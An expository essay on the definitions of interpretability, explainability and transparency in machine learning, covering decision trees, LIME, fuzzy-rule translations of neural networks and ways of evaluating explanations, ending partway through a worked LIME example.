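# Interpretability and explainability of machine-learning models: definitions in the IEEE literature and the case for transparency

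## Why trained models are called black boxes

Interpretability, explainability and transparency refer to a person's ability to understand what a machine-learning model does and why. Researchers define the three words in conflicting ways, and some treat them as synonyms, but they largely agree on the underlying problem, which is that many models in use today are black boxes. People can observe a black box's inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other, even when they can see every number inside it. Engineers have worked on this problem since the 1990s, mostly because users want to know how a machine works before they rely on it and because someone has to find the fault when it fails.

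### What is inside a trained model

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the details of a loan application, into an output, such as an estimate of the risk that the applicant will default. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program runs the function on a large set of examples and adjusts the parameters until the outputs are close to the right answers. Because nobody chooses the values by hand, an engineer can train a model that works without knowing why it works.

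In some models the parameters are easy to read anyway. A linear model multiplies each input feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, write it as

y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ

where the x's are the features, the k's are the coefficients and a₀ is a baseline. If x₁ is the applicant's income and k₁ is negative, a higher income lowers the estimated risk, and the size of k₁ gives the amount. A decision tree is a branching series of questions (is the income above a certain level? has the applicant missed a payment?) that ends in a verdict, and anyone can trace a short one with a finger. Models like these are inherently interpretable, which means that they are simple or structured enough for a person to understand them directly.

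A model's size and inputs affect its interpretability as much as its type does, though. Mumuni and Mumuni warn that coefficients are not a reliable guide when features are correlated, as income and rent usually are. Knowing the coefficient of a single pixel doesn't help much either, since a single pixel means nothing to a person. *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) cites the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's remark that a linear model with very many inputs is no more interpretable in itself than a compact neural network.

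A neural network consists of many small units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The weights are the model's parameters. No single step is much harder to follow than the linear model above, but there are far more steps. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) gives figures for ResNet, a popular network for classifying images, which has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations for one picture. A person who checked one operation per second without stopping would need more than three hundred years. They would then know that the arithmetic was right, but they still could not say what in the picture led to the answer "dog", or what answer a slightly different picture would get without repeating the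 calculation.

Gilpin and colleagues use "completeness" to mean how accurately, and in how many situations, an explanation lets a person anticipate a system's behaviour. A printout of every parameter and operation in ResNet is a perfectly complete explanation of it, but a person cannot understand it.

Even a small network can be hard to interpret. Van der Zwaag, Slump and Spaanenburg (2002), in *Analysis of Neural Networks in Terms of Domain Functions*, examined networks that detect edges in images. Each unit took its input from a window of five by five pixels, so it had 25 weights, few enough to print on a line or two but still hard to make sense of as a row of numbers. They rewrote the weights as a combination of differential operators, the standard tools for measuring how brightness changes across an image. One unit turned out to behave like a first-order operator, and a unit from another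 network like a second-order one. The weights were already visible, and the analysis described them in terms that other engineers knew.

Today's networks have far more than 25 weights. A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions or write programs. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a 2026 language model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at any one step. The total is about 56,000 times that of ResNet. Anyone may download all the parameters. In November 2026, the company also made those of a successor of about the same size available for download, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

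Some writers also call a model a black box when its owner keeps it secret. Marcinkevičs and Vogt adopt a definition of this kind from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. By this definition, even a five-question decision tree is a black box if a bank refuses to publish it. Publishing a model ends the secrecy but does not make the model easier to understand, and most of the research is about this difficulty of understanding.

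### Ways of explaining a model

When a short decision tree or a small linear model is inadequate, engineers have mostly relied on post hoc explanation, in which a separate method is applied after training to explain the model's behaviour. In *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) call such methods passive and contrast them with active ones, which change the network's design or training to make it easier to understand. Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as the refusal of a particular applicant, while a global explanation covers the whole model, including what leads it to refuse applicants in general. Zhang and colleagues treat the two as ends of a scale, with explanations of groups of similar inputs in between.

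A common way to explain a black box is to fit a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates it either everywhere or near one input. The best-known example is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. It makes many slightly altered copies of one input, runs the black box on each copy, and fits a small linear model to the results. The coefficients then indicate which features affected the output near that input. Gilpin and colleagues find surrogates attractive because an engineer can run one beside the original and measure its faithfulness, meaning how well the two agree. However, a surrogate that agrees closely with the black box near one input may not agree with it near another.

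A saliency map is a picture that marks the parts of an input that most influenced the output. Gilpin and colleagues describe two ways to make one. An engineer can cover one patch of the image at a time and record how much the output changes, or, with access to the model's parameters, calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Zhang and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, the map is not yet an explanation, because the viewer has to supply the reason. It might mark a dog's ear, for example, but the viewer has to guess whether the shape of the ear or the colour of the fur mattered.

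Rule extraction turns a network into if-then rules or a decision tree. Decompositional methods derive rules for each unit inside the network separately. Pedagogical methods use the network to generate examples, without examining its internal units, and fit rules that map its inputs directly to its outputs. The result is a global surrogate. Both kinds of method can produce results too large to understand. Van der Zwaag and colleagues complained that most networks have so many inputs that the extracted rules become too numerous to read. Gilpin and colleagues report a similar problem with DeepRED, a later method for deep networks, whose trees closely match the original network but can be very large.

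### The IEEE and where its definitions come from

A good deal of this work appeared in the publications of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), formed in 1963 when two older engineering societies merged. IEEE now has over 533,000 members in more than 190 countries. By its own estimate, it publishes about 30 percent of the world's literature in electrical engineering, electronics and computer science, in more than 200 journals and the proceedings of over 1,800 conferences a year. It also sets standards, of which 1,144 were active in February 2024, according to IEEE's *At a Glance*.

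A definition in a journal article or conference paper applies only within that paper. A standard sets requirements that a manufacturer may commit to meeting, so its definitions must allow someone to check whether a product meets those requirements.

IEEE authors take many of their definitions from elsewhere, so understanding their terms requires reading work published outside the IEEE. The survey by Zhang and colleagues appeared in an IEEE journal, but its definition of interpretability extends one that the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim published outside the IEEE. The survey also draws on Lipton, as do Marcinkevičs and Vogt, who were not writing for the IEEE.

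### From rule extraction to language models

People wanted machines to explain their outputs before neural networks made this difficult. Early AI programs applied explicit logical rules, and Gunning and Aha recall in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that such a program could print a trace of its inference steps as the basis for an explanation. But the programs proved too brittle for the real world, and the traces, though complete and readable, did not give users the understanding they needed.

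When neural networks came back into favour in the late 1980s, people complained that they were black boxes. In 2002, van der Zwaag and colleagues looked back on a decade of attempts to analyse networks and asked how users could trust a machine without knowing how it works or what it will do under extreme circumstances. They had airlines, power stations and hospitals in mind. They added that networks learn from examples, and examples of extreme circumstances are rare. They also listed debugging among the merits of analysis, citing a 1995 survey of rule extraction by Robert Andrews and colleagues. The analysis of trained networks was a tiny field, making up about half a percent of the neural-network literature in a search of several major patent databases.

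A similar concern arose in fuzzy modelling, which describes a system by rules with graded terms, such as "if the room is warm, lower the heating a little". Engineers valued these rules because people could read them. Once programs began to fit the rules to data, however, more accurate models often had more rules and vaguer ones, which made them harder to read. Researchers connected the two lines of work by extracting fuzzy rules from neural networks, and they found that certain networks could be translated exactly into such rules.

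The abbreviation XAI, for explainable artificial intelligence, dates from a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It caught on only after DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, took it up. By then deep neural networks, which have many layers, were very successful but also behaved strangely. Zhang and colleagues recall that researchers could change a network's answer at will by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice, and could produce pictures resembling white noise that a network classified as some object with 99.99 percent confidence.

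According to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), DARPA formulated the programme in 2015, started the research in 2017 and ended it in 2021. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and another studied the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha write that the agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" partly because of this interest in psychology. DARPA wanted to serve end users, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to act on a system's recommendation, and it judged explanations by whether they helped those users.

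Surveys soon followed, and between 2018 and 2021 they sorted the methods into families and collected reasons for wanting transparency. By 2021 there were enough of them for *A Comprehensive Taxonomy* to be a survey of surveys. The surveys did not settle the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues found no clear consensus on what interpretability means, and Marcinkevičs and Vogt thought that an all-purpose definition might be infeasible or unnecessary.

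Since then, the systems that people most want to understand have often been large language models. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) attributes their opacity to their many parameters, extensive training data and complex design. The older methods are still useful, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) classes LIME and related methods among those that treat the model as a black box. It contrasts them with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal parts of a network and the computations they carry out. It compares this research to decompiling a program, which means recovering readable code from the binary file that a computer runs.

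Researchers are far from finished reverse-engineering trained models. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes how they record the activity of certain components while a model processes one prompt, then insert that activity while the model responds to another. This has let them pinpoint where a model stores certain facts. But even when they have strong evidence that information about a concept is stored in one place, they can sometimes change that information by altering a different part of the model.

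The old choice between simple models and explanations after the fact has also returned with large language models. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) says post hoc analysis remains the default, but objects that nearly all of it, including some mechanistic tools, works on an approximation of the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces this weakness to ordinary training, which optimises only prediction and so does not guarantee that a later method will find variables that both make sense to a person and drive the output. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) calls for "an overdue paradigm shift" in its subtitle.

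Two questions have remained open from the edge detectors to Kimi K3. The first is what interpretability, explainability and transparency mean, and whether the same system can meet one definition but not another. The second is whether the engineers of 2002 were right that a model's workings must be open to inspection before people can have good reason to trust it and before engineers can debug it.

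## Interpretability as explanation in terms a person understands

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...", wording they adapted from a dictionary entry for "interpret". A bank could tell a refused applicant that their debt-to-income ratio is too high, show them the records of three similar borrowers who defaulted, or hand over the whole decision tree, and the definition does not settle which of these counts as an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that they have no formal definition of "explanation". Some researchers have modelled explanations on logical proofs and others on descriptions of a mechanism, and psychologists at the time had only begun to ask why some explanations are better than others. The definition also leaves open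 which terms to use and who must understand them, since "debt-to-income ratio" is everyday language to a loan officer and jargon to many applicants.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that much of the field judged interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it". Some researchers found a system useful in practice and concluded that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as linear models with few non-zero coefficients, and then looked for the most accurate model in that class. Neither approach provides a way to compare the interpretability of a model that uses few features with that of one that matches each case to a few typical examples.

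### Rules and familiar terms

Zhang and colleagues keep this definition and try to specify two parts of it. They write that explanations should ideally be logical rules ("if P, then Q") or something a person can turn into such rules. They also write that understandable terms should come from knowledge of the model's field of application, or from common knowledge if the task needs nothing more. They use "interpretability", "explainability" and "understandability" as synonyms.

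A network that classifies images receives pixels, but a person thinks in patches of the image or in visual concepts such as colours, textures and objects. A language network computes with embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words, but a person needs the words. In bioinformatics, the raw input is a sequence, and the familiar unit is a motif, a short pattern that recurs in many sequences.

Some methods include this translation. When LIME explains an image, it switches whole patches on and off, so each coefficient of its small linear model corresponds to a patch rather than a pixel. Zhang and colleagues also describe a method by Been Kim and others that measures how much a concept such as stripes matters to the answer "zebra". An engineer collects pictures with and without stripes, records the activity each picture produces in one layer of the network, and finds a plane that separates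 the two groups. The direction perpendicular to the plane represents "stripes". If a small step in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra", stripes count in favour of that answer.

Zhang and colleagues rank explanations by how explicit they are. Rules are the most explicit. For a refused loan, a rule might be "refuse if the income is below 30,000 and the applicant has missed a payment." Accounts of what a unit inside the network responds to, such as irregular income, rank second. Attribution, which includes saliency maps, ranks third and would show only that the missed payment influenced the result most. Examples rank last. The bank would show the applicant earlier cases that the model treats as similar, and the applicant would have to work out what they have in common.

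The ranking orders explanations by how much they leave the reader to work out, not by how well readers understand them. Zhang and colleagues justify the special standing of rules by common acknowledgement rather than experiments. In *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, Hüllermeier (2017) complains that people assume without question that rules are easier to understand than formulas.

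Zhang and colleagues accept some odd consequences of the definition. They write that the source code of the Linux operating system is interpretable, although it might overwhelm a developer. A very deep decision tree is also interpretable, as is a linear model with a huge number of inputs, as long as each input means something to a person. They anticipate the objection that nobody could work through such models in their head, and reply that the models are still interpretable.

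This argument has some merit, because a programmer who suspects a fault in Linux can open the relevant file and read it, whereas a file of ResNet's weights would tell them nothing. But Zhang and colleagues do take size into account elsewhere. They say that the number of rules or the depth of a tree measures whether an explanation is "efficiently interpretable", and they advise engineers to limit the depth because the explanation will otherwise be useless in practice. An explanation can therefore meet their definition, by being in a language people can read, and still be too long for anyone to finish.

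### Following a model from input to output

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) starts from the limits of human understanding. He divides transparency, meaning how open a model's workings are to inspection, into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. Suppose a bank uses a tree with three levels of questions, and an applicant earns 42,000 a year, owes 10,000 and missed a payment last year. The first question is whether the applicant's income exceeds 30,000. It does, so the next question is whether they missed a payment in the past year. They did, so the last question is whether their debts exceed 40 percent of their income. The debts are about 24 percent of income, so the output is approval.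 This prediction takes three steps, and the whole tree has only 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 questions.

A full decision tree with d levels has 2ᵈ − 1 questions, but any one prediction passes through only d of them. With twenty levels, a person who spends five seconds on each question can trace the prediction for one applicant in less than two minutes. Reading all 1,048,575 questions at the same pace would take about two months without a break. A linear model, by contrast, uses every input for every prediction. With 5,000 inputs, one prediction takes 5,000 multiplications and 5,000 additions, or about 14 hours at five seconds each.

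| Model | Steps for one prediction | Size of the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Loan tree with three levels | 3 | 7 questions |
| Tree with twenty levels | 20 | 1,048,575 questions |
| Linear model with 5,000 inputs | 10,000 | 5,001 numbers |
| ResNet | about 10 billion | about 50 million parameters |

Lipton noticed this gap between the length of a path and the size of a tree, and suggested that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one for the path and one for the tree. Someone who has followed the twenty steps knows why the model approved this applicant. But if the applicant's income had changed the answer to the top question, the path would have run through the other half of the tree, which contains 524,287 questions that this person has never seen.

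Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently interpretable, since a tree can be too deep, or a list of rules too unwieldy, for anyone to follow. He admits that "reasonable" time is subjective, but thinks human capacity is so limited that people would disagree by no more than several orders of magnitude.

Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The twenty-level tree is decomposable if every question in it is as plain as "is the income above 30,000?". The edge detectors of 2002 would not have been decomposable until the analysis restated their weights as differential operators. Linear models are often not decomposable, because matching a neural network's accuracy may require heavily processed features that no longer mean much to anyone.

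Even a part of a model that seems easy to understand can mislead. Lipton gives the example of a linear model that predicts flu risk. The coefficient for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Someone who looks only at a positive coefficient could conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably leads to a single solution, even on unseen data. Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep learning offered no such guarantee. The guarantee is useful to an engineer who has to retrain a model automatically every night, but it does not explain to an applicant why they were refused.

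Researchers still use Lipton's three notions, though not always in his sense. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by them and limits the depth of its ordinary decision trees to keep them simulatable. But it uses "algorithmic transparency" for models whose mathematical path from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. A neural network with published weights could arguably meet that definition, though it would not meet Lipton's.

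### Counting rules in fuzzy systems

Engineers who built fuzzy systems turned interpretability into numbers because they used programs to search for good rules, and such a search requires a quantity to improve. Accuracy was easy to measure, but the engineers also needed a measure of readability.

A fuzzy set gives each value a degree of membership between 0 and 1, so a room at 19 degrees might have a membership of 0.6 in the set "warm". Hüllermeier reproduces a system of eight expert rules that predicts how strongly a dye will colour polyester. Under one rule, the colour yield is medium if the temperature is high and the dye concentration is low. A person can read the system in a minute, since it has three input features (temperature, time and concentration), seven fuzzy sets to describe them, and 21 conditions across its eight rules.

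*Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems* (Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera, 2011) sorts interpretability measures by whether they concern size or meaning, and by whether they apply to the rules or to the fuzzy sets.

| | Rules | Fuzzy sets |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Number of rules; number of conditions | Number of fuzzy sets; number of features |
| Meaning | No contradictions; few rules active at once | Every value belongs to some set; each set has a value that fits it fully; each set is distinct enough to name |

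Most work used measures of size. Gacto and colleagues prefer the total number of conditions to the number of rules because it also reflects the length of the rules. They found no widely accepted measures of meaning.

The best developed of these is distinguishability, which asks whether two fuzzy sets differ enough to deserve different names. Roubos and Setnes (2001), in *Compact and Transparent Fuzzy Models and Classifiers Through Iterative Complexity Reduction*, an article in *IEEE Transactions on Fuzzy Systems*, measure the similarity of two sets A and B by dividing their overlap by their combined extent:

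S(A, B) = Σ min(A, B) / Σ max(A, B)

The sums run over the possible values of the feature. Suppose five temperatures count as "mild" to degrees 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, and as "warm" to degrees 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The smaller degrees at each temperature add up to 1 and the larger ones to 3, so the similarity is about 0.33. Scores range from 0 for sets that don't overlap to 1 for identical sets. Roubos and Setnes merge two sets when their score passes a threshold, and found thresholds between 0.4 and 0.7 generally suitable.

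They tried this on a simulated industrial plant. Their program started with five rules and ten fuzzy sets, alternated between merging similar sets and retuning the model, and ended with five rules and five sets at about the same accuracy. The reader had half as many terms to learn, but the number of rules, the most popular measure, did not change. Engineers still use the same ratio, for example in *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination* (2026).

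The number of rules also doesn't show how they combine. In the dyeing system, one rule predicts a high yield at medium temperature and high concentration. Another predicts a medium yield under the same conditions if the time is short. Both apply to a short run, and the prediction depends on a formula for merging them that isn't part of either rule. *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* (2025) translates a fuzzy classifier into ordinary rules with sharp boundaries. A classifier with N fuzzy rules may need up to N × 2ᴺ⁻¹ sharp rules, which is 1,024 for eight fuzzy rules, though the number should be much lower in practice. Two classifiers with almost the same number of fuzzy rules can need very different numbers of sharp ones.

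Hüllermeier's main complaint is that the names of fuzzy sets can become misleading when the sets are learned from data. An expert who writes the rules decides what "high temperature" means, but a program that fits the sets to data shifts them to wherever the predictions improve, and a few outliers can distort them. The label "high" may then be attached to a range that no dyer would call high. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) describes a stricter standard called cointension, under which a fuzzy model is interpretable only if its sets mean what a reader takes their names to mean. Counting the rules or measuring the overlap between sets cannot establish this, because it depends on what the reader has in mind.

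### Testing explanations on people

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted experiments to take over where their definition stopped, and they described three kinds of evaluation.

Application-grounded evaluation uses real people and the real task. For a model meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, researchers have doctors make diagnoses using its explanations and check whether the doctors catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how much human-written explanations help. This method gives the most direct evidence, but it is hard to carry out because experts have little time.

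Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations on people but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can take part. In one version, participants see two explanations and choose the better one. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and a new input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would need to change for the model to give a different answer, such as approving a loan it had refused.

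These tests measure different things. Asking people to choose between two explanations measures their preference, and they may prefer an explanation that does not help them predict the model. Lipton warns that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy subjective demands may produce plausible but misleading ones. Forward simulation is less prone to this problem because it has right and wrong answers.

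Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants. The researcher picks a formal proxy for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree, and shows that a method does well on it. All the counts from fuzzy modelling are proxies of this kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this form of evaluation most appropriate once experiments with human participants have validated the proxy or the type of model.

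*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tried to provide such evidence for mathematical formulas. Its survey measured simulatability by asking people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability by asking how the formula behaves as one variable changes. Lipton had not said how to measure either, so the researchers chose the questions themselves.

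### Interpretable to whom

A measure of interpretability that works for one group of people may fail for another. Doshi-Velez and Kim think that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem leaves something out, and they expect the right kind of explanation to vary with the user's expertise and time. A clinician who knows that autism and ADHD are both developmental conditions can treat them as one unit, while a layperson has to consider them separately. Someone at a patient's bedside needs an answer quickly, but a scientist may have hours. They also suggest that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms what they know over a smaller, more opaque one, which would count against equating interpretability with a small number of rules.

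Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, calls interpretability an opinion because it depends on how the judge understands a model and on what that judge likes. Two judges can therefore form completely different ideas of how the same model works. There is some evidence of such disagreement. When Alonso and Magdalena ran a web poll to evaluate the most widely used interpretability indices for fuzzy systems, they received very diverse answers.

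The poll also found some recognisable types of user, which suggests that the disagreement is not random. *Combining users preferences and quality criteria into a new index* (2010), a paper from an IEEE congress, therefore proposes an index that engineers can adapt to the rankings that different users expect. Adapting the index makes it more useful to each group, but it may then measure what people like instead of what they understand.

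Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, make the audience part of their definition. They call an interpretation relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. A patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same genetic model, but Murdoch and colleagues add that these should be consistent with one another. They treat descriptive accuracy, the degree to which an interpretation captures what the model has learned, as objective, so it does not depend on the audience.

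Lipton's point about orders of magnitude also limits the objection. Even if one person is a hundred times more patient than another, both will agree that a person can understand the three-step loan tree and can't follow ResNet's ten billion operations, though they may well disagree about the linear model with 5,000 inputs.

Leblanc's word "opinion" also seems too strong. Whether a loan officer can predict a decision tree's output for the next applicant depends on the officer, but it is still a matter of fact, which forward simulation can establish. Lipton asks authors to settle on a specific definition whenever they call a model interpretable. It would help if they also named the person and the task, because an experiment could then prove the claim wrong.

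## Whether an explanation is accurate to the model

An explanation can be easy to understand and still give a false idea of the model. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that they were refused because their income is too low, but the model actually refused them because of a missed payment. The bank's explanation is short and uses familiar terms, so it meets most of the definitions above, but it is wrong. In a 2018 paper for an IEEE conference on data science, Gilpin and colleagues therefore judge an explanation by its completeness as well as its interpretability. A description is interpretable, in their sense, if it is simple enough for a person to understand and uses a vocabulary that means something to that person. They call a system "explainable" only if it has both qualities.

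### Why completeness and readability conflict

There is no conflict for the three-level loan tree, because its seven questions fit on a card and anyone with the card can predict every decision.

With the twenty-level tree, the bank has to choose between a short card and an accurate one. It could print only the top three levels and end each branch with the verdict that the full tree reaches most often from there. That card again has seven questions, but it will be wrong about every applicant whose verdict depends on a question further down. Printing ten levels takes 1,023 questions and never produces more mistakes than printing three. The reader needs all 1,048,575 questions to be sure of every verdict. Gilpin and colleagues make the general point that the most accurate explanations are hard for people to interpret, and that the descriptions easiest to interpret often have little predictive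 power.

The printout of all of ResNet's parameters and operations is at the far end of this scale. It counts as perfectly complete because it determines the output for every input. This is a little awkward, because the definition measures completeness by what an explanation allows a person to anticipate, and nobody could finish the arithmetic needed to anticipate an output from the printout.

Gilpin and colleagues recommend judging a method by how it performs along the whole curve from most readable to most complete, because its performance at a single point shows little. They cite Herman's warning that people who rate explanations tend to favour simple ones. They consider it unethical to win trust with a simplified description if users cannot understand its limitations.

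Forward simulation does not depend on such ratings, but researchers cannot tell from a low score whether the explanation was unreadable or inaccurate. They therefore also need tests of accuracy alone.

This accuracy is usually called faithfulness, and an explanation can be faithful without being complete in Gilpin's sense. A correct account of why a model refused one applicant is faithful, though it may be of no use to the next applicant. Some authors use "complete" more narrowly. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a review for the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, apply it to scores that add up to the model's output. If a model puts an applicant's risk at 0.5, and the explanation assigns 0.3 to a low income and 0.2 to a missed payment, the explanation is complete in this sense, but the applicant still does not know what would happen if they earned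 more.

### An exact translation into fuzzy rules

Some engineers hoped to make a neural network readable without losing accuracy by rewriting it in another form. In *Are Artificial Neural Networks Black Boxes?* (*IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks*), Benitez, Castro and Requena (1997) proved that each network in a class of neural networks with one hidden layer is equivalent to a set of fuzzy rules. The rules give exactly the same output as the network for every input.

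Each hidden unit puts its weighted sum of the inputs through the logistic function

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The function equals 0.5 at zero, approaches 1 for large positive totals and approaches 0 for large negative ones. Its value can therefore serve as a fuzzy degree of truth for the statement "the total is large".

That statement is not much use to a reader, because it concerns a weighted sum of all the inputs at once. A readable rule needs a separate condition for each input, and some way to combine the conditions that gives back exactly what the unit computes. "And" and "or" do not do this. Benitez and colleagues used an operator called i-or, short for "interactive or":

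i-or(a, b) = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

The proof depends on the identity s(x + y) = i-or(s(x), s(y)), which takes only a few lines to derive. Let a = s(x). Then 1 − a = e⁻ˣ / (1 + e⁻ˣ), and dividing the first by the second gives a / (1 − a) = eˣ. In the same way, b = s(y) gives b / (1 − b) = eʸ. Multiplying the two ratios gives

ab / ((1 − a)(1 − b)) = eˣ⁺ʸ

Let c = s(x + y). By the same reasoning, c / (1 − c) = eˣ⁺ʸ, which equals the left-hand side above. Solving for c gives c = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)), which is i-or(a, b).

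With x = 1 and y = 2, s(1) is about 0.731 and s(2) is about 0.881. Their product is 0.644, and the product of 0.269 and 0.119 is 0.032. Dividing 0.644 by the sum of the two products, 0.676, gives 0.953, which is also s(3).

An engineer can apply the identity repeatedly to split a unit with any number of inputs. Each hidden unit becomes one rule of the form "if w₁x₁ is large i-or w₂x₂ is large, then add this much to the output", and the network's output is the sum of the rules' contributions. *Uncertainty of data, fuzzy membership functions, and multi-layer perceptrons* (Duch, 2004) states the same identity and calls the result a fuzzy additive system.

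The new operator is closer to weighing evidence for and against than to what most people mean by "or". A condition that is true to degree 0.5 has no effect, since i-or(0.5, b) = b. Degrees of 0.9 and 0.1 cancel out, giving 0.5, while two degrees of 0.9 reinforce each other, giving about 0.99.

Castro, Mantas and Benitez (2002), in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks by Means of Fuzzy Rules*, criticised a rule that the earlier method had produced for classifying iris flowers, because the thresholds in its conditions were far outside the measurements of any real flower. Such rules are based on a standard collection of 150 flowers, with petals between 1 and 6.9 centimetres long and sepals between 4.3 and 7.9, according to SciLifeLab's *Iris flower measurements* (2023).

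An exact translation can go wrong in this way. Suppose that a unit gives petal length a weight of 0.1, and that "large" means a degree of truth of at least 0.9, which the logistic function reaches at about 2.2. The weighted length reaches 2.2 only when the petal is 22 centimetres long, so the rule begins "if the petal is longer than about 22 centimetres". A botanist would conclude that the rule never applies, because the longest petal in the collection is less than a third of that length. Yet for real petals the condition is true to a degree between 0.52 and 0.67, and the rule uses these values to compute the right answer.

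Castro and colleagues repaired the method so that the conditions fit the range of each input and the rules still reproduce the network exactly. This gave readers sensible thresholds, but it required another new and unfamiliar operator for joining the conditions. They also appealed to the principle of incompatibility, formulated in 1973 by Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic. It holds that as a system becomes more complex, people become less able to make statements about it that are both precise and meaningful, until the two qualities almost exclude each other. Gilpin and colleagues reached much the same view of neural networks 45 years after Zadeh.

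Duch tried to make the translation more natural by putting the fuzziness in the measurements instead of the rules. A cinema may have the sharp rule "admit anyone aged 16 or over", but its staff can only estimate a customer's age. If the estimate is 17 and errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year, the probability that the customer is old enough is 0.84. A logistic unit with a suitable weight gives almost the same number, 0.85. We can therefore read its output as the probability that a sharp rule holds for an uncertain measurement, which is easier to understand than i-or. Duch still warns that large sets of fuzzy rules are often as opaque as a neural network.

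The equivalence also holds for newer networks, many of which replace the logistic function with ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen (2026), in *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, prove that ReLU networks whose weights are fractions have the same expressive power as certain fuzzy logics. Since a unit's value can be any number and a degree of truth must lie between 0 and 1, they first scale the values down. The network's weights and biases correspond to constants in the formulas. This equivalence in expressive power doesn't make a large network any easier to read.

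### A simple model that is right near one input

LIME makes the opposite choice and gives up exactness to get something short. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of an input x as

ξ(x) = argmin [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ], over all g in G

Here f is the black box and G is a family of simple models, such as linear models or decision trees. "Argmin" means LIME picks the g in G that makes the sum in brackets smallest.

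L measures how badly g imitates f near x. For each altered copy z of the input, LIME squares the difference between the two models' outputs and multiplies it by a weight πₓ(z). It then adds up the results:

L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

Each copy's weight is e^(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original. The weight is close to 1 for copies that resemble the original and close to 0 for distant ones. The engineer chooses the width σ, which determines how large an area counts as "near".

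Ω penalizes complexity, measured, for example, by the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set a maximum number of words and make the penalty infinite for any explanation that exceeds it. Without the penalty, the best imitation of f could be as complicated as f.

A made-up black box with a single input shows what the formula gains and loses. (LIME itself switches words or patches of an image on and off, but a number keeps the arithmetic short.) Suppose the model estimates the risk that a borrower will default from their age alone:

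f(age) = 0.1 + (age − 45)² / 2500

The risk is lowest at 45 and rises on either side. An applicant aged 25 has a risk of 0.26 and asks why. The engineer makes copies of the application with ages 24 and 26 and sets σ to 1.2 years, which gives each copy about half the weight of the original. The straight line that fits the three points best is

g(age) = 0.26 − 0.016 × (age − 25)

| Age | Risk according to the black box | Risk according to the surrogate |
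|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.276 | 0.276 |
| 25 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| 26 | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| 30 | 0.190 | 0.180 |
| 45 | 0.100 | −0.060 |
| 65 | 0.260 | −0.380 |

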